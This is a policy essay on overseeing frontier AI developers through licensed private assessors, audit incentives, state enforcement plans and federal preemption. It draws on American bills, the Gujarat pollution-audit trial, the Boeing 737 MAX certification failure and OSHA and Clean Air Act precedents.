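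Penalties may also discourage ambitious promises. Suppose a company thinks it could secure its model weights against foreign spies by a certain date but sees a 10 percent chance of finishing 100 days late. At $1 million a day, including that date in its framework would carry an expected penalty of $10 million, which the company could avoid by leaving the date out. Minimum contents reduce this problem because companies can't omit the required subjects, but they don't help with subjects they don't cover.

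Anthropic's rewrite rests on a different argument, that a company which pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals without making the world safer. The models of AI races give this some support. But it is an argument for binding all the rivals at once, and a common minimum standard would remove much of the reason to let each company weaken its own rules.

Most of these objections apply to requiring approval for every change. A law could instead let a company strengthen its framework immediately but require 30 days' notice before weakening it, so that an assessor could object in time. ARI proposes a related rule for the national standards, under which technical details could change but the margin of safety could never fall. Some changes would strengthen a framework in one respect and weaken it in another. A new biological test might catch more help with viruses but less help with toxins,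 and the company would naturally call it an improvement. The law could require the company to run the old and new tests together until the assessor had compared them, which would take some money and staff time but wouldn't delay the new test.

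## Licensing the organisations that assess developers

An assessor who can object before a developer weakens its safety framework protects the public only if the assessor is competent and willing to displease the developer. Licensing should ensure both. The government licenses assessors, the assessors examine developers, and somebody then checks the assessors' work.

That last check matters because a lenient assessment suits everyone involved. Suppose a developer pays an assessor $5 million a year and the assessor overlooks a serious gap in the developer's safeguards. The developer avoids an expensive fix, the assessor keeps its client, and officials receive a reassuring report. The gap will stay hidden unless somebody repeats part of the assessment, an employee speaks up or an accident exposes it.

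### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an early case for private assessors in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They propose requiring developers to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator of their choice. The regulators could be companies or nonprofits.

The government first sets outcomes, either as numerical targets or as broader principles. Private regulators then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, uses banking as an example. A government might set a minimum level of consumer access to credit and let licensed regulators work out how banks should reach it. For AI, the private regulators would turn the government's outcomes into technical requirements. American bills give assessors a smaller job,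 mainly judging a framework that the developer wrote.

Competition should make regulation cheaper and better suited to the technology. If one regulator needs eight weeks and $4 million to establish that a model is safe enough, and another finds a way to do it as reliably in three weeks for $2 million, developers will choose the second.

Developers choosing between private regulators would favour one that was faster because it skipped the difficult tests. Hadfield and Clark argue that regulators wouldn't compete on how well they protect the public, because each would have to meet the government's outcomes to keep its licence. This works where officials can measure the outcomes, such as by counting loans, but they can't judge a regulator by counting catastrophes.

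Suppose a strict private regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe among its clients to 0.1 percent a year, while a lenient one allows 1 percent. Over five years, the strict regulator has a 99.5 percent chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 95 percent chance. Their records will probably look identical, even though the lenient regulator allows ten times the annual risk. Officials need to judge private regulators on something more frequent than catastrophes, such as the faults they miss that are found when somebody else repeats their tests.

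Assessors also need staff who understand frontier models, and many such people have worked for developers or own shares in them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making staff sell their shares, barring recent industry employees from assessors' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest but shrink an already small pool of candidates.

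An early version of California's SB 813 would have made lenient certifiers more attractive to developers. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have approved private certifiers for three years at a time. In injury lawsuits, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A developer that expected this presumption to save it $20 million in damages could have paid generously for a certificate and left any certifier that hesitated to grant one. The legislature dropped the presumption before passing the bill.

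### What the American laws require

California's governor signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. No developer has to hire one. If somebody sues a developer that has passed an audit, the court may consider the audit but doesn't have to accept its conclusions.

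AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration is easier to obtain than a licence usually is. Auditors must describe their methods and the standards they use, but the agency doesn't have to test whether the methods work.

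The rules on independence are more demanding. An auditor may not review its own work, and its staff may not discuss working for the company while they are auditing it. It also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in what is being audited. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final version lets them accept a job there as soon as they finish. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

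Illinois goes further by requiring audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's framework requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the audit requirement, so the first auditors may have little conduct to examine.

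The table compares these state laws with the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit of large developers and its ongoing assessment of very large ones.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | What access does the assessor get? | How does the assessor lose its licence or status? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | The developer may pay market rates, but not according to the result | No legal right of access | Under procedures the agency has yet to write, which must consider conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor security, among other things |
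| California AB 1405 | The law doesn't say; normally the company | The law doesn't say; it allows reasonable pay | No legal right of access, but the auditor must report gaps in the evidence | The agency can remove it for a violation, after giving it notice and a chance to respond |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, but not according to the result | All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules the developer may set | It needs no licence |
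| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | The developer, but not according to the result | Materials, records, staff and systems, under security rules the developer may set | It needs no licence |
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | The developer, from among licensed assessors | The bill doesn't say; presumably the developer | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, with only narrow security restrictions | The Under Secretary must revoke the licence on any of six grounds |

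All of these laws leave the choice of assessor to the developer. A ban on result-based fees stops a developer from paying a bonus for a favourable report, but not from hiring a different assessor the next year. An assessor with two clients of equal size therefore risks half its income whenever it gives one of them a failing assessment. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers only the yearly audit, so the Under Secretary would have to use the rules on conflicts of interest to extend it to licensed assessors.

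Illinois and the FRONTIER Act's rules for yearly audits also let a developer limit access by forbidding note-taking and requiring auditors to read documents on its premises. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare test reports from different months. For licensed assessors, the bill allows only restrictions narrowly tailored to protect confidential business information.

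### When an assessor must raise the alarm

Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, if a licensed assessor finds that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order. The assessor can choose whether to refer lesser violations to the Attorney General.

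The 72 hours start only when the assessor reaches its own conclusion, so an assessor that feared losing its client could delay the report by asking for more tests. Regulations could reduce this temptation by requiring a preliminary report whenever a test result crosses a stated level, even if the assessor hasn't decided what it means.

An assessor would also have reason to be strict, because the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it has verified lack adequate safeguards, unless the assessor identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The other grounds for revocation are a misleading application, failure to follow the approved plan, loss of independence, obsolete methods and breach of the assessor's other duties. Fathom argues that the power to revoke licences keeps competing assessors accountable for what happens in practice.

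The exception could lead assessors to write defensive reports. An assessor that lists 200 possible weaknesses has some protection if one of them later proves serious, but the developer may not know which five to fix first. The threat of revocation also depends on officials finding out that an assessment was wrong. If they rely on the assessor's own reports, they will mostly find failures it has already disclosed.

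Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed assessors, because the bill protects them from claims over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because an assessor with $50 million in assets couldn't pay for a disaster costing many billions and might not find insurance. But the bill's protection is so broad that a careless assessor could owe victims nothing. Congress could instead make careless assessors liable up to a fixed amount, such as five times their annual fee.

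### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors chosen by the companies they inspect probably comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting factories to hire an approved outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a randomised trial, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

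The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned auditors to factories at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they had technicians repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

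Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (mainly soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, so the auditors evidently knew what result their clients needed.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. The factories' pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

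The researchers found that auditing firms working under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. Inaccurate reporting was therefore mostly due to incentives, not a lack of skill or equipment. Government approval hadn't been enough to keep auditors honest while the factories could choose and pay them.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A technician can also check an auditor's smoke reading by measuring the chimney again, but no instrument can measure whether an AI developer's safety framework is adequate. The Gujarat results apply most directly to the factual parts of an AI assessment, which somebody else can repeat, for example by running the same biological test on the same version of a model or checking when engineers first used that version.

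### Paying assessors to find faults

In *Both eyes open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han model how a government should pay private regulators of AI companies. They compare *bounty incentives*, which pay a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour, with *vigilant incentives*, which pay it unless it misses unsafe behaviour. They find that vigilant incentives can sustain a market that deters companies from neglecting safety, while bounty incentives destabilise such a market.

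A simpler example with invented numbers shows one weakness of bounties. Suppose a careful assessor catches 80 percent of unsafe developers and a careless one catches 10 percent, but careful work costs $400,000 more per assessment. The government pays assessors $2 million for each unsafe developer they catch. If half the developers are unsafe, a careful assessor earns an average of $400,000 per assessment after the extra cost, and a careless one earns $100,000. Assessors therefore take care, and developers have good reason to become safer.

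If only one developer in ten is unsafe, a careful assessment loses the assessor an average of $240,000, while a careless one earns $20,000. Assessors then stop looking carefully or leave the business, and developers can start neglecting safety again.

With a vigilant incentive, the government pays $2 million unless the assessor misses an unsafe developer. If one developer in ten is unsafe, a careful assessor earns $1.56 million on average, enough to stay in business. But a careless assessor earns $1.82 million on average, because most developers are safe. In this example, the risk of losing one fee is too small a penalty to make careful work more profitable.

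Suppose an assessor that misses a violation also loses its licence, which is worth $8 million in future profits. Careful work now earns $1.4 million and careless work $1.1 million, so assessors have a reason to be careful even when violations are rare. This calculation assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only one in five, careless work earns $260,000 more than careful work.

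Bova, Di Stefano and Han likewise conclude that regulatory markets need a vigilant government regulator to assess how well they work. They also find that overly generous payments can lead to too much regulation, so these should be avoided unless the harm to outsiders is large enough to make reducing risk the priority. In their model, regulatory markets balance safety against overregulation much better than direct government regulation when the government is uncertain about the risks. This theoretical result supports private assessors only where officials can find out what the assessors have missed.

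A regulator could test whether assessors catch problems by planting faults. American officials test airport security by sending people through checkpoints with hidden weapons, so they know what the screeners should find. An AI regulator could ask a developer to insert a false entry in its test records, or to give assessors a model with a dangerous ability that its builders had hidden. Developers would need to cooperate without warning the assessor, which might be difficult when the two work together every day.

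### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows what can happen when a government delegates certification without keeping track of the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved manufacturers use their own employees to certify many parts of an aircraft on its behalf. The FAA's engineers couldn't review every component of a modern airliner, and safety had improved for decades under this system.

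When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing later gave the software much more power to move the tail, but some of the FAA officials responsible for reviewing the aircraft didn't learn of the change. The software could act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

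The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and the FAA in its 2020 report. The Boeing unit that did the delegated work had about 1,500 employees, while the FAA office that supervised it had about 45. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the Boeing certification staff who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who may do such work and making it easier to punish managers who interfere.

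AI assessors would be more independent than Boeing's certifiers, who worked for the company they were certifying, so the comparison is a weaker argument against private assessors. But the FAA also lacked information about a crucial change, and independence alone wouldn't prevent that. For example, a developer might give a model new tools for internal use a week after its assessor had finished testing. The FRONTIER Act requires very large developers to answer an assessor's requests for access, but its section on assessors doesn't require them to report such a change unprompted, and an assessor is unlikely to request records of a change it doesn't know about. A duty to notify the assessor before any substantial change in a model's abilities or use would fix this at little cost.

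### Which safeguards the evidence supports

The Gujarat trial supports barring developers from choosing their assessors or paying them directly. A public body could instead collect a fee from every covered developer, pool the money and assign assessors from the licensed list. Some developers may accept part of this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), quotes Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Anthropic would still have developers engage their own evaluators.

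Assigning assessors to developers has drawbacks, because each new assessor needs time to understand the developer's systems and is another possible source of leaks. If learning the systems takes three months, it takes up a quarter of a one-year term but only about 8 percent of a three-year term. Longer terms therefore make sense, provided that the developer can't influence the choice of the next assessor.

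Assigning assessors to developers would also remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, because developers could no longer choose a faster or cheaper assessor. The government could preserve some competition by giving more work to assessors whose findings others can reproduce. Assessors would then compete on accuracy, and lenient ones would lose business.

Repeated checks are easier to introduce because developers can still choose their assessors. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an additional assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Having a different assessor recheck a random fifth of the main findings would resemble the checks in Gujarat. If the Under Secretary used this power only after an accident, it would do little to keep assessors careful beforehand.

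The evidence for strict employment rules is weaker. Waiting periods probably prevent some favours, but the Gujarat auditors became more honest without them. A law that barred all former industry staff but let developers choose their assessors would exclude many of the most capable people and leave the main conflict of interest in place.

### Are there enough qualified assessors?

There probably aren't enough capable AI auditors to license at the moment. The committee's analysis quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The groups were opposing AB 1405, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but they complained specifically that auditors lacked agreed procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. An earlier version of SB 53 required a yearly independent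 audit of large developers, but the final law doesn't. The committee found in July 2026 that California had never enacted an audit requirement for AI systems.

Assessing frontier developers doesn't require many people. If six very large developers each required 15 full-time specialists, and repeating a fifth of the work took another 18, the total would be 108. At $600,000 per person including equipment and overheads, they would cost about $65 million a year, or $11 million per developer. A company that only just qualified as very large spends enough on AI development each year that $11 million would be about 0.3 percent of it. Money is therefore less of an obstacle than finding 108 people with the right skills who don't already work for a developer.

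Licensing costs could be a bigger problem for small assessors. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the state agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the register. The bill lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the register. If that cost were $5 million a year and fees from only 20 auditors covered all of it, each would pay $250,000 a year. The register covers auditors of all kinds of AI, so many more may register and the fee may be lower, but the state might still need to subsidise new entrants.

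California's laws give people some reason to become auditors but don't guarantee them any work. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. Illinois will create steady demand for auditors from 2028, but they won't need a licence.

The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage by delaying its requirement. Very large developers would have to hire an assessor starting one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. If that happened on 1 July 2028, the duty would begin on 1 July 2029 and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

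The opposite problem is that licensing a single assessor would start the countdown to the assessment duty for every very large developer. That assessor might then have six clients and more work than it could handle, with no competitor to replicate its findings. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed assessors, their capacity and their independence. It would be safer to begin the duty only after several assessors had qualified, and to have government examiners do the work if too few had qualified by a fixed date.

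## State safety plans approved by a national authority

If there are too few private assessors, state governments could supply some of the examiners needed. A state with an approved plan would enforce the rules in place of national officials, who would resume enforcement if the state did the job badly.

Under an approved plan, the state controls the inspection of its own firms, usually with federal money to help pay for it. The national authority gets inspectors who know local industry and doesn't have to employ them. But a national authority that has withdrawn its own inspectors may struggle to take over from a lenient state. Two American laws of 1970, on workplace safety and clean air, use versions of this arrangement and deal differently with states that fall short.

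### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act lets a state take over from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces. OSHA's *Quick Facts and Information about State Plans* lists 29 plans, some of which cover only state and local government workers.

OSHA's *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health; Proposed Reconsideration and Revocation* (2022) describes how a state gains approval and keeps it:

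1. The state submits a plan that names a responsible agency, gives inspectors the right to enter workplaces, bans advance notice of inspections, and provides enough money and qualified staff. Its standards and their enforcement must be "at least as effective" as the federal ones.
2. OSHA grants initial approval if the plan meets these criteria or will meet them. The state starts work, but OSHA can still enforce the law there, and the two agree on how to divide the job.
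3. After at least three years, OSHA can grant final approval if the state's actual performance is as effective as its own. It then gives up its power to enforce the law in the areas that the plan covers.
4. OSHA keeps evaluating the state. Whenever the agency adopts a new standard, the state generally has six months to adopt the same one or an equally effective alternative. For an emergency standard, it has 30 days.

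The federal government pays up to half the cost of each plan, according to AIHA's *Federal OSHA to Leave Arizona State Plan in Place* (2023). This gives states a reason to maintain their own spending. If a state that contributes $5 million cuts its share to $4 million, the most it can receive from OSHA also falls to $4 million, and the programme loses $2 million in all. States have made such cuts anyway, and Safety+Health's *State Plan evaluations* reports that a lack of money left some of them short of their staffing targets, which can mean fewer inspections.

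OSHA publishes an evaluation of each plan every year. If a state falls short, OSHA can revoke the plan's final approval, which restores federal enforcement alongside the state's. Before doing so, it must publish its reasons, accept comments for 35 days, and hold a hearing if anyone raises substantial objections. In more serious cases, it can withdraw approval of the whole plan.

### The dispute with Arizona

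Arizona has had final approval since 1985. In 2012 its legislature required home builders to protect workers from falls only at heights of 15 feet or more, while the federal rule applied from 6 feet. A roofer working 10 feet up had less protection in Arizona than in a state where OSHA inspected workplaces. After two years of fruitless meetings, OSHA proposed in 2014 to revoke the state's final approval, and in 2015 it formally rejected the weaker rule. Arizona then returned to the federal requirement.

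OSHA proposed revocation again in April 2022. Arizona had failed for more than six years to raise its maximum fines to match the federal ones, and it had adopted several standards late or not at all. It had also failed to adopt a June 2021 emergency standard that protected healthcare workers from COVID-19. The state's industrial commission suggested that Arizona law allowed it to adopt an emergency standard only if it found grave danger itself.

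The second threat also worked. By July 2022, Arizona had adopted the three outstanding standards and passed a law to keep its fines in line with federal ones. Another new law allowed the state to adopt an emergency standard when OSHA finds a grave danger. Part of the problem was missing paperwork, since Arizona had already adopted two inspection programmes that OSHA had listed as not adopted. OSHA dropped the case in February 2023 (OSHA, *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health*, 2023).

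OSHA never had to take over in Arizona, so the threat of revocation has some force. But it took about three years to restore the fall protection rule and longer to fix the fines, and workers had weaker protection in the meantime. The agency's complaints were mostly about rules the state hadn't adopted, which officials can check from a list. Public reports had also shown that Arizona was carrying out fewer inspections. OSHA set these reports aside when it withdrew its proposal because they weren't part of its 2022 notice, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA says it won't revoke Arizona's State Plan status*. The agency said it was working with the state on the problem.

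Fewer inspections can do as much damage as a weak rule. If a state's inspections and its chance of catching a violation both fall by half, the expected penalty does too, even if the state's rules still match the federal ones word for word. Unions asked OSHA to revoke its approval of South Carolina's plan, complaining about its effectiveness. Barab (2023) notes that their petition relied largely on data OSHA compiles for its own yearly evaluations.

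### Clean air

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much of certain pollutants the outdoor air may contain. Each state then has up to three years to write a *state implementation plan*, which sets out how it will meet the limits. A state might put strict controls on power stations, for example, and looser ones on paper mills. The EPA must reject a plan that would leave the state's own air over the limits or significantly interfere with a downwind state's efforts to meet them, as the Cato Institute's *Why States, Not EPA, Should Set Pollution Standards* explains.

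A state that fails to fix the plan for an area with dirty air faces two sanctions. After 18 months, large new or expanded plants in the area must normally offset each ton of pollution they add with a two-ton cut elsewhere. Six months later, the state normally starts to lose federal highway money. The EPA must also write a *federal implementation plan* within two years of rejecting the state's, unless the state has corrected the problem by then. The federal plan binds polluters directly, so a state can't protect them by refusing to act.

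The duty to downwind states, known as the "good neighbor" provision, had little effect for a long time. The EPA measured compliance by the air inside each state, so a state could comply by sending its pollution elsewhere, for example through tall chimneys. The United States had two chimneys higher than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 in 1985 (Revesz 1997, *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*). The Cato Institute, which opposes federal pollution standards, complained that in a quarter of a century the EPA had repeatedly enforced a state's duty to clean up its own air but not its duty to its neighbours.

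The EPA began to enforce the good neighbor duty more seriously in 1998, when it told 22 states to revise their plans. In 2014 the Supreme Court let the agency consider how cheaply each state could cut its emissions. But lower courts soon suspended the EPA's 2023 federal plan in about half of the 23 states it covered, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court blocked enforcement in the states that had asked for a halt. The Court thought the EPA had probably not explained why limits designed for 23 states still made sense for the states still covered.

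The highway sanctions are also weakest against free-riding. They apply when a state fails to clean up its own air, but rejecting a state's good neighbor plan doesn't trigger them by itself. The EPA's main remedy is then to write a federal plan, which the affected states can fight in court for years.

### Do states compete by weakening their rules?

A state might tolerate pollution because it wants to attract a factory or because the pollution harms people elsewhere. A national government should respond differently in each case.

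Suppose a filter would cost a factory $5 million and prevent $10 million in harm to people nearby. A state that wants to attract the factory would do better to keep its filter rule and offer a $5 million tax cut than to drop the rule, because the tax cut would cost residents half as much as the pollution. But if $9 million of the harm falls on a neighboring state, dropping the rule costs the first state's residents only $1 million, so the state has reason to drop it instead of offering the tax cut.

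The fear that states will weaken their rules to attract firms is the *race to the bottom* argument for national standards. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, attacks it in four steps:

- States that compete for factories are selling the right to locate there. Competition among sellers is usually good for society, so somebody has to show why this kind is different.
- In the leading economic model, by Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, competing states tax firms just enough to cover the public services they use. They tighten environmental rules until residents value a little more protection no more than the wages it would cost them. This is also the best outcome for society.
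- When states or firms are powerful enough to bargain, competition can make rules too weak or too strict. A powerful firm can extract a lax rule, while a powerful state can impose an excessive one.
- If national law stops states from competing over pollution, they will compete over something else, such as taxes or other kinds of regulation.

Kirsten Engel, another law professor, replied in *State Environmental Standard-Setting* (1997) that the Oates and Schwab model assumes perfect competition, which doesn't describe states trying to attract industry. According to Revesz, she accepted that the direction of the resulting error is hard to predict but thought this mattered less than it might seem. He disagrees because excessively strict state rules would justify a national maximum, not the minimum standards that Engel defends.

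Revesz is right that competition alone doesn't show that states will be too lenient. His fourth step is less convincing, because the country may be much better off if a national rule stops states from competing by tolerating a small chance of a catastrophe and they compete over taxes instead. The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. *A Cross Country Comparison of Decentralization and Environmental Protection* finds that studies provide evidence of regulatory competition within federal systems but struggle to establish whether it is destructive.

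Revesz accepts that harm crossing state borders justifies national regulation, at least where the states can't easily negotiate a solution among themselves. He thinks a national limit on the pollution leaving each state would deal with this harm better than uniform rules for every factory. The evidence is also somewhat better on this question.

### Rivers below state borders

The Clean Water Act lets the EPA authorise a state to issue pollution permits and enforce them. States took over this work at different times, and seven hadn't done so by 1995. The federal standards apply whether the EPA or the state issues the permits, so any change after a state takes over should reflect how the state uses its discretion.

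In *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, Sigman (2005) used these dates to look for free-riding in data from 501 monitoring stations on American rivers between 1973 and 1995. She combined summer measurements of five common pollutants into an index of water quality. The average station scored about 60, which means the water was clean enough for fishing but not quite for swimming.

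She then compared each station's water before and after the state upstream took over its permits. This removes the effect of permanent differences between places, such as a large city on the riverbank. She also adjusted for changes in income, land use, river flow and temperature.

Sigman found that water quality was about 4 percent lower at stations downstream of a state that ran its own programme, a loss of about 2.4 points on an average score of 60. Her margin of error implies a range of roughly 1 to 7 percent. She found no clear change in water quality when a station's own state took over the programme, so the states don't appear to have become more lenient everywhere.

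The result is suggestive but not robust. When Sigman used yearly averages instead of summer ones, the loss fell to 2 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Rivers that formed state borders were about 6 percent dirtier when at least one of the states had taken over, but this finding also weakened when she changed the method. She also compared stations above and below the same border and found little evidence that states move pollution towards their edges.

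Other research has found similar results. Sigman describes a study of paper mills by Gray and Shadbegian, who found more pollution where people in other states would benefit more from reducing it. In an early version of a paper on rivers around the world, Sigman found that decentralised countries had higher levels of a pollutant that travels between regions, but not of one that stays local.

The damage in the American study was modest. Sigman estimates that free-riding cost downstream households $17 million in 1983, excluding anything their states spent on extra treatment. A separate study put the benefits of the whole Clean Water Act at $11 billion a year. Local control may be worth more than it costs, so Sigman doesn't conclude that the federal government should take the permits back. It could instead pay states to protect their neighbours or charge them when they don't.

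Her finding is still evidence that a national minimum standard is not enough. State officials had wide discretion over permits, and limits for sewage plants of similar size could differ by several orders of magnitude. In 1995 the states carried out 81 percent of inspections under the act. When Arkansas refused to apply federal limits to municipal sewage, the EPA's regional office said its only recourse was to take back the programme, which it called "an unrealistic option".

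### Supervising AI developers from their home states

River pollution thins out as it flows downstream, so a state with a careless factory usually suffers some of the worst damage. But a dangerous AI model could help someone attack a hospital in any state or in another country. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which has about 12 percent of the American population, so Californians would bear only about that share of the harm from their models if it fell evenly across the country.

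A legislature that considered only Californians' interests would therefore reject any safeguard that cost the state more than 12 percent of the harm it prevented nationwide. In practice, shareholders elsewhere would pay part of the cost. California's law on frontier developers was also the first such state law to take effect, which suggests its legislators care about more than this calculation. But the law mostly requires what developers already do, so it is a weak test of whether the state would accept a large cost to protect everyone else.

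Making the host state responsible for enforcement could also lead states to compete for developers by supervising them less strictly. Ordinary state laws avoid this problem because they can apply to any developer that offers its model in the state, so moving the company's headquarters achieves little. Under a state plan based on location, a developer that disliked its supervisor could get a new one by moving to another state. A state that depended on two or three rich companies for tax revenue would then have a reason to be lenient. Revesz expects a powerful firm to obtain lax rules in this situation, which also resembles the one in Gujarat, where letting firms choose their auditors corrupted pollution reports.

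A national AI authority would gain less from state plans than OSHA does. OSHA needs the states' help because workplaces are everywhere, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. If three states each built a team that could test for biological risks, they would compete for the same few specialists and repeat much of the same research. Revesz likewise sees little reason for every state to assess the dangers of a pollutant separately. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) argues that federal agencies will be able to attract the people needed to evaluate model development far more easily than states will. It also argues that the extreme risks of general models call for federal expertise because many of those risks concern national security.

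### What a state plan for frontier AI would need

Prominent proposals for sharing authority over AI divide that authority by subject. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest separating model development from deployment as a natural starting point. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) thinks the federal government should ideally be the main regulator of frontier development, with Congress displacing only the kinds of state law that its own rules replace. He doesn't propose that states apply to run a federal programme.

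A state plan for frontier developers would therefore have to borrow from other industries. The last column of the table sketches one possible version.

| Feature | Workplace safety | Clean air | Possible plan for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for approval | Rules and enforcement at least as effective as federal ones | The state meets national limits without significantly interfering with its neighbours | The same as for workplace safety, with federal examiners repeating some inspections |
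| Time to adopt a new national standard | Usually six months; 30 days in an emergency | Up to three years to submit a new plan | 30 days for new safety tests |
| Federal enforcement under an approved plan | OSHA gives it up in covered areas after final approval | The EPA can enforce the state's plan | Continues permanently |
| Response to failure | Federal enforcement returns after a formal process | Sanctions and a federal plan | Federal examiners take over after 90 days unless the state has fixed the problem |

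The most important change would be to measure what share of serious violations state inspectors find. Suppose federal examiners repeat a fifth of a state's inspections and find ten serious violations, of which the state had reported four. The state's enforcement would fall short of the national standard even if its rules matched. A law could set a minimum detection rate in advance, so that officials could establish that a state had failed without years of negotiation.

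The national authority should also never give up its own power to inspect. OSHA has to revoke a state's final approval before it can resume enforcement. If the AI authority faced the same requirement, a model could spread around the world while officials were still collecting comments. The authority would need to keep enough federal examiners to use its inspection power, which removes much of the saving from relying on states.

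To stop developers from choosing a lenient supervisor, the national authority could assign each developer to a state for five years, even if the company moved its headquarters. Other states should be able to demand a federal inspection if they suspect the supervising state is too lenient. The Clean Air Act gives downwind states a similar right to petition the EPA about particular sources of pollution.

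Funding would need to reflect how much of the benefit goes to people outside the state. If California's programme cost $20 million a year and prevented $60 million in expected harm across the country, Californians would gain about $7 million. If the federal government paid half the cost, as the law allows for workplace safety, the state would spend $10 million and lose by taking part. If the federal government paid 88 percent, roughly the share of the benefit that goes to people outside California, the state would spend $2.4 million and gain. With a federal share that high, Congress might reasonably prefer to hire the examiners itself.

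State plans look more useful for downstream firms than for frontier developers. A state that already inspects hospitals could check whether their AI tools make dangerous errors in patients' notes, and most of the people this protected would live in that state. There are also far more hospitals than frontier developers, so national officials would need the states' help. Nuclear regulation already divides the work this way. States can take over licensing many medical and industrial uses of radioactive material, while the federal government keeps control of reactors.

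## Whether states may demand more than the national minimum

A state needs no federal approval to pass an ordinary law, but Congress can displace that law later. Whether states may demand more than a national standard depends on how Congress words one clause. Between June and November 2026, Lori Trahan proposed three versions of that clause, the first two with Jay Obernolte. Each version would leave the states with different powers.

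### Three versions of one clause

Trahan and Obernolte released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a discussion draft on 4 June. It would bar states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. "Development" covers everything a developer does to a model before making it available for use, including testing whether it is safe enough to release. States could still apply general laws, such as those on negligence, and regulate what happens at release or afterwards.

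The ban covered every AI model, but the draft's safety duties covered only frontier developers. The draft would have voided a state rule requiring companies to check a hiring model for bias during training, with no federal rule to replace it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would also have displaced a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson of ARI charged that the draft would turn a floor set by the states into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

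The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft's requirement for outside audits would have expired on the same day, so if Congress did nothing, the states would have regained their powers just as the federal audit requirement ended.

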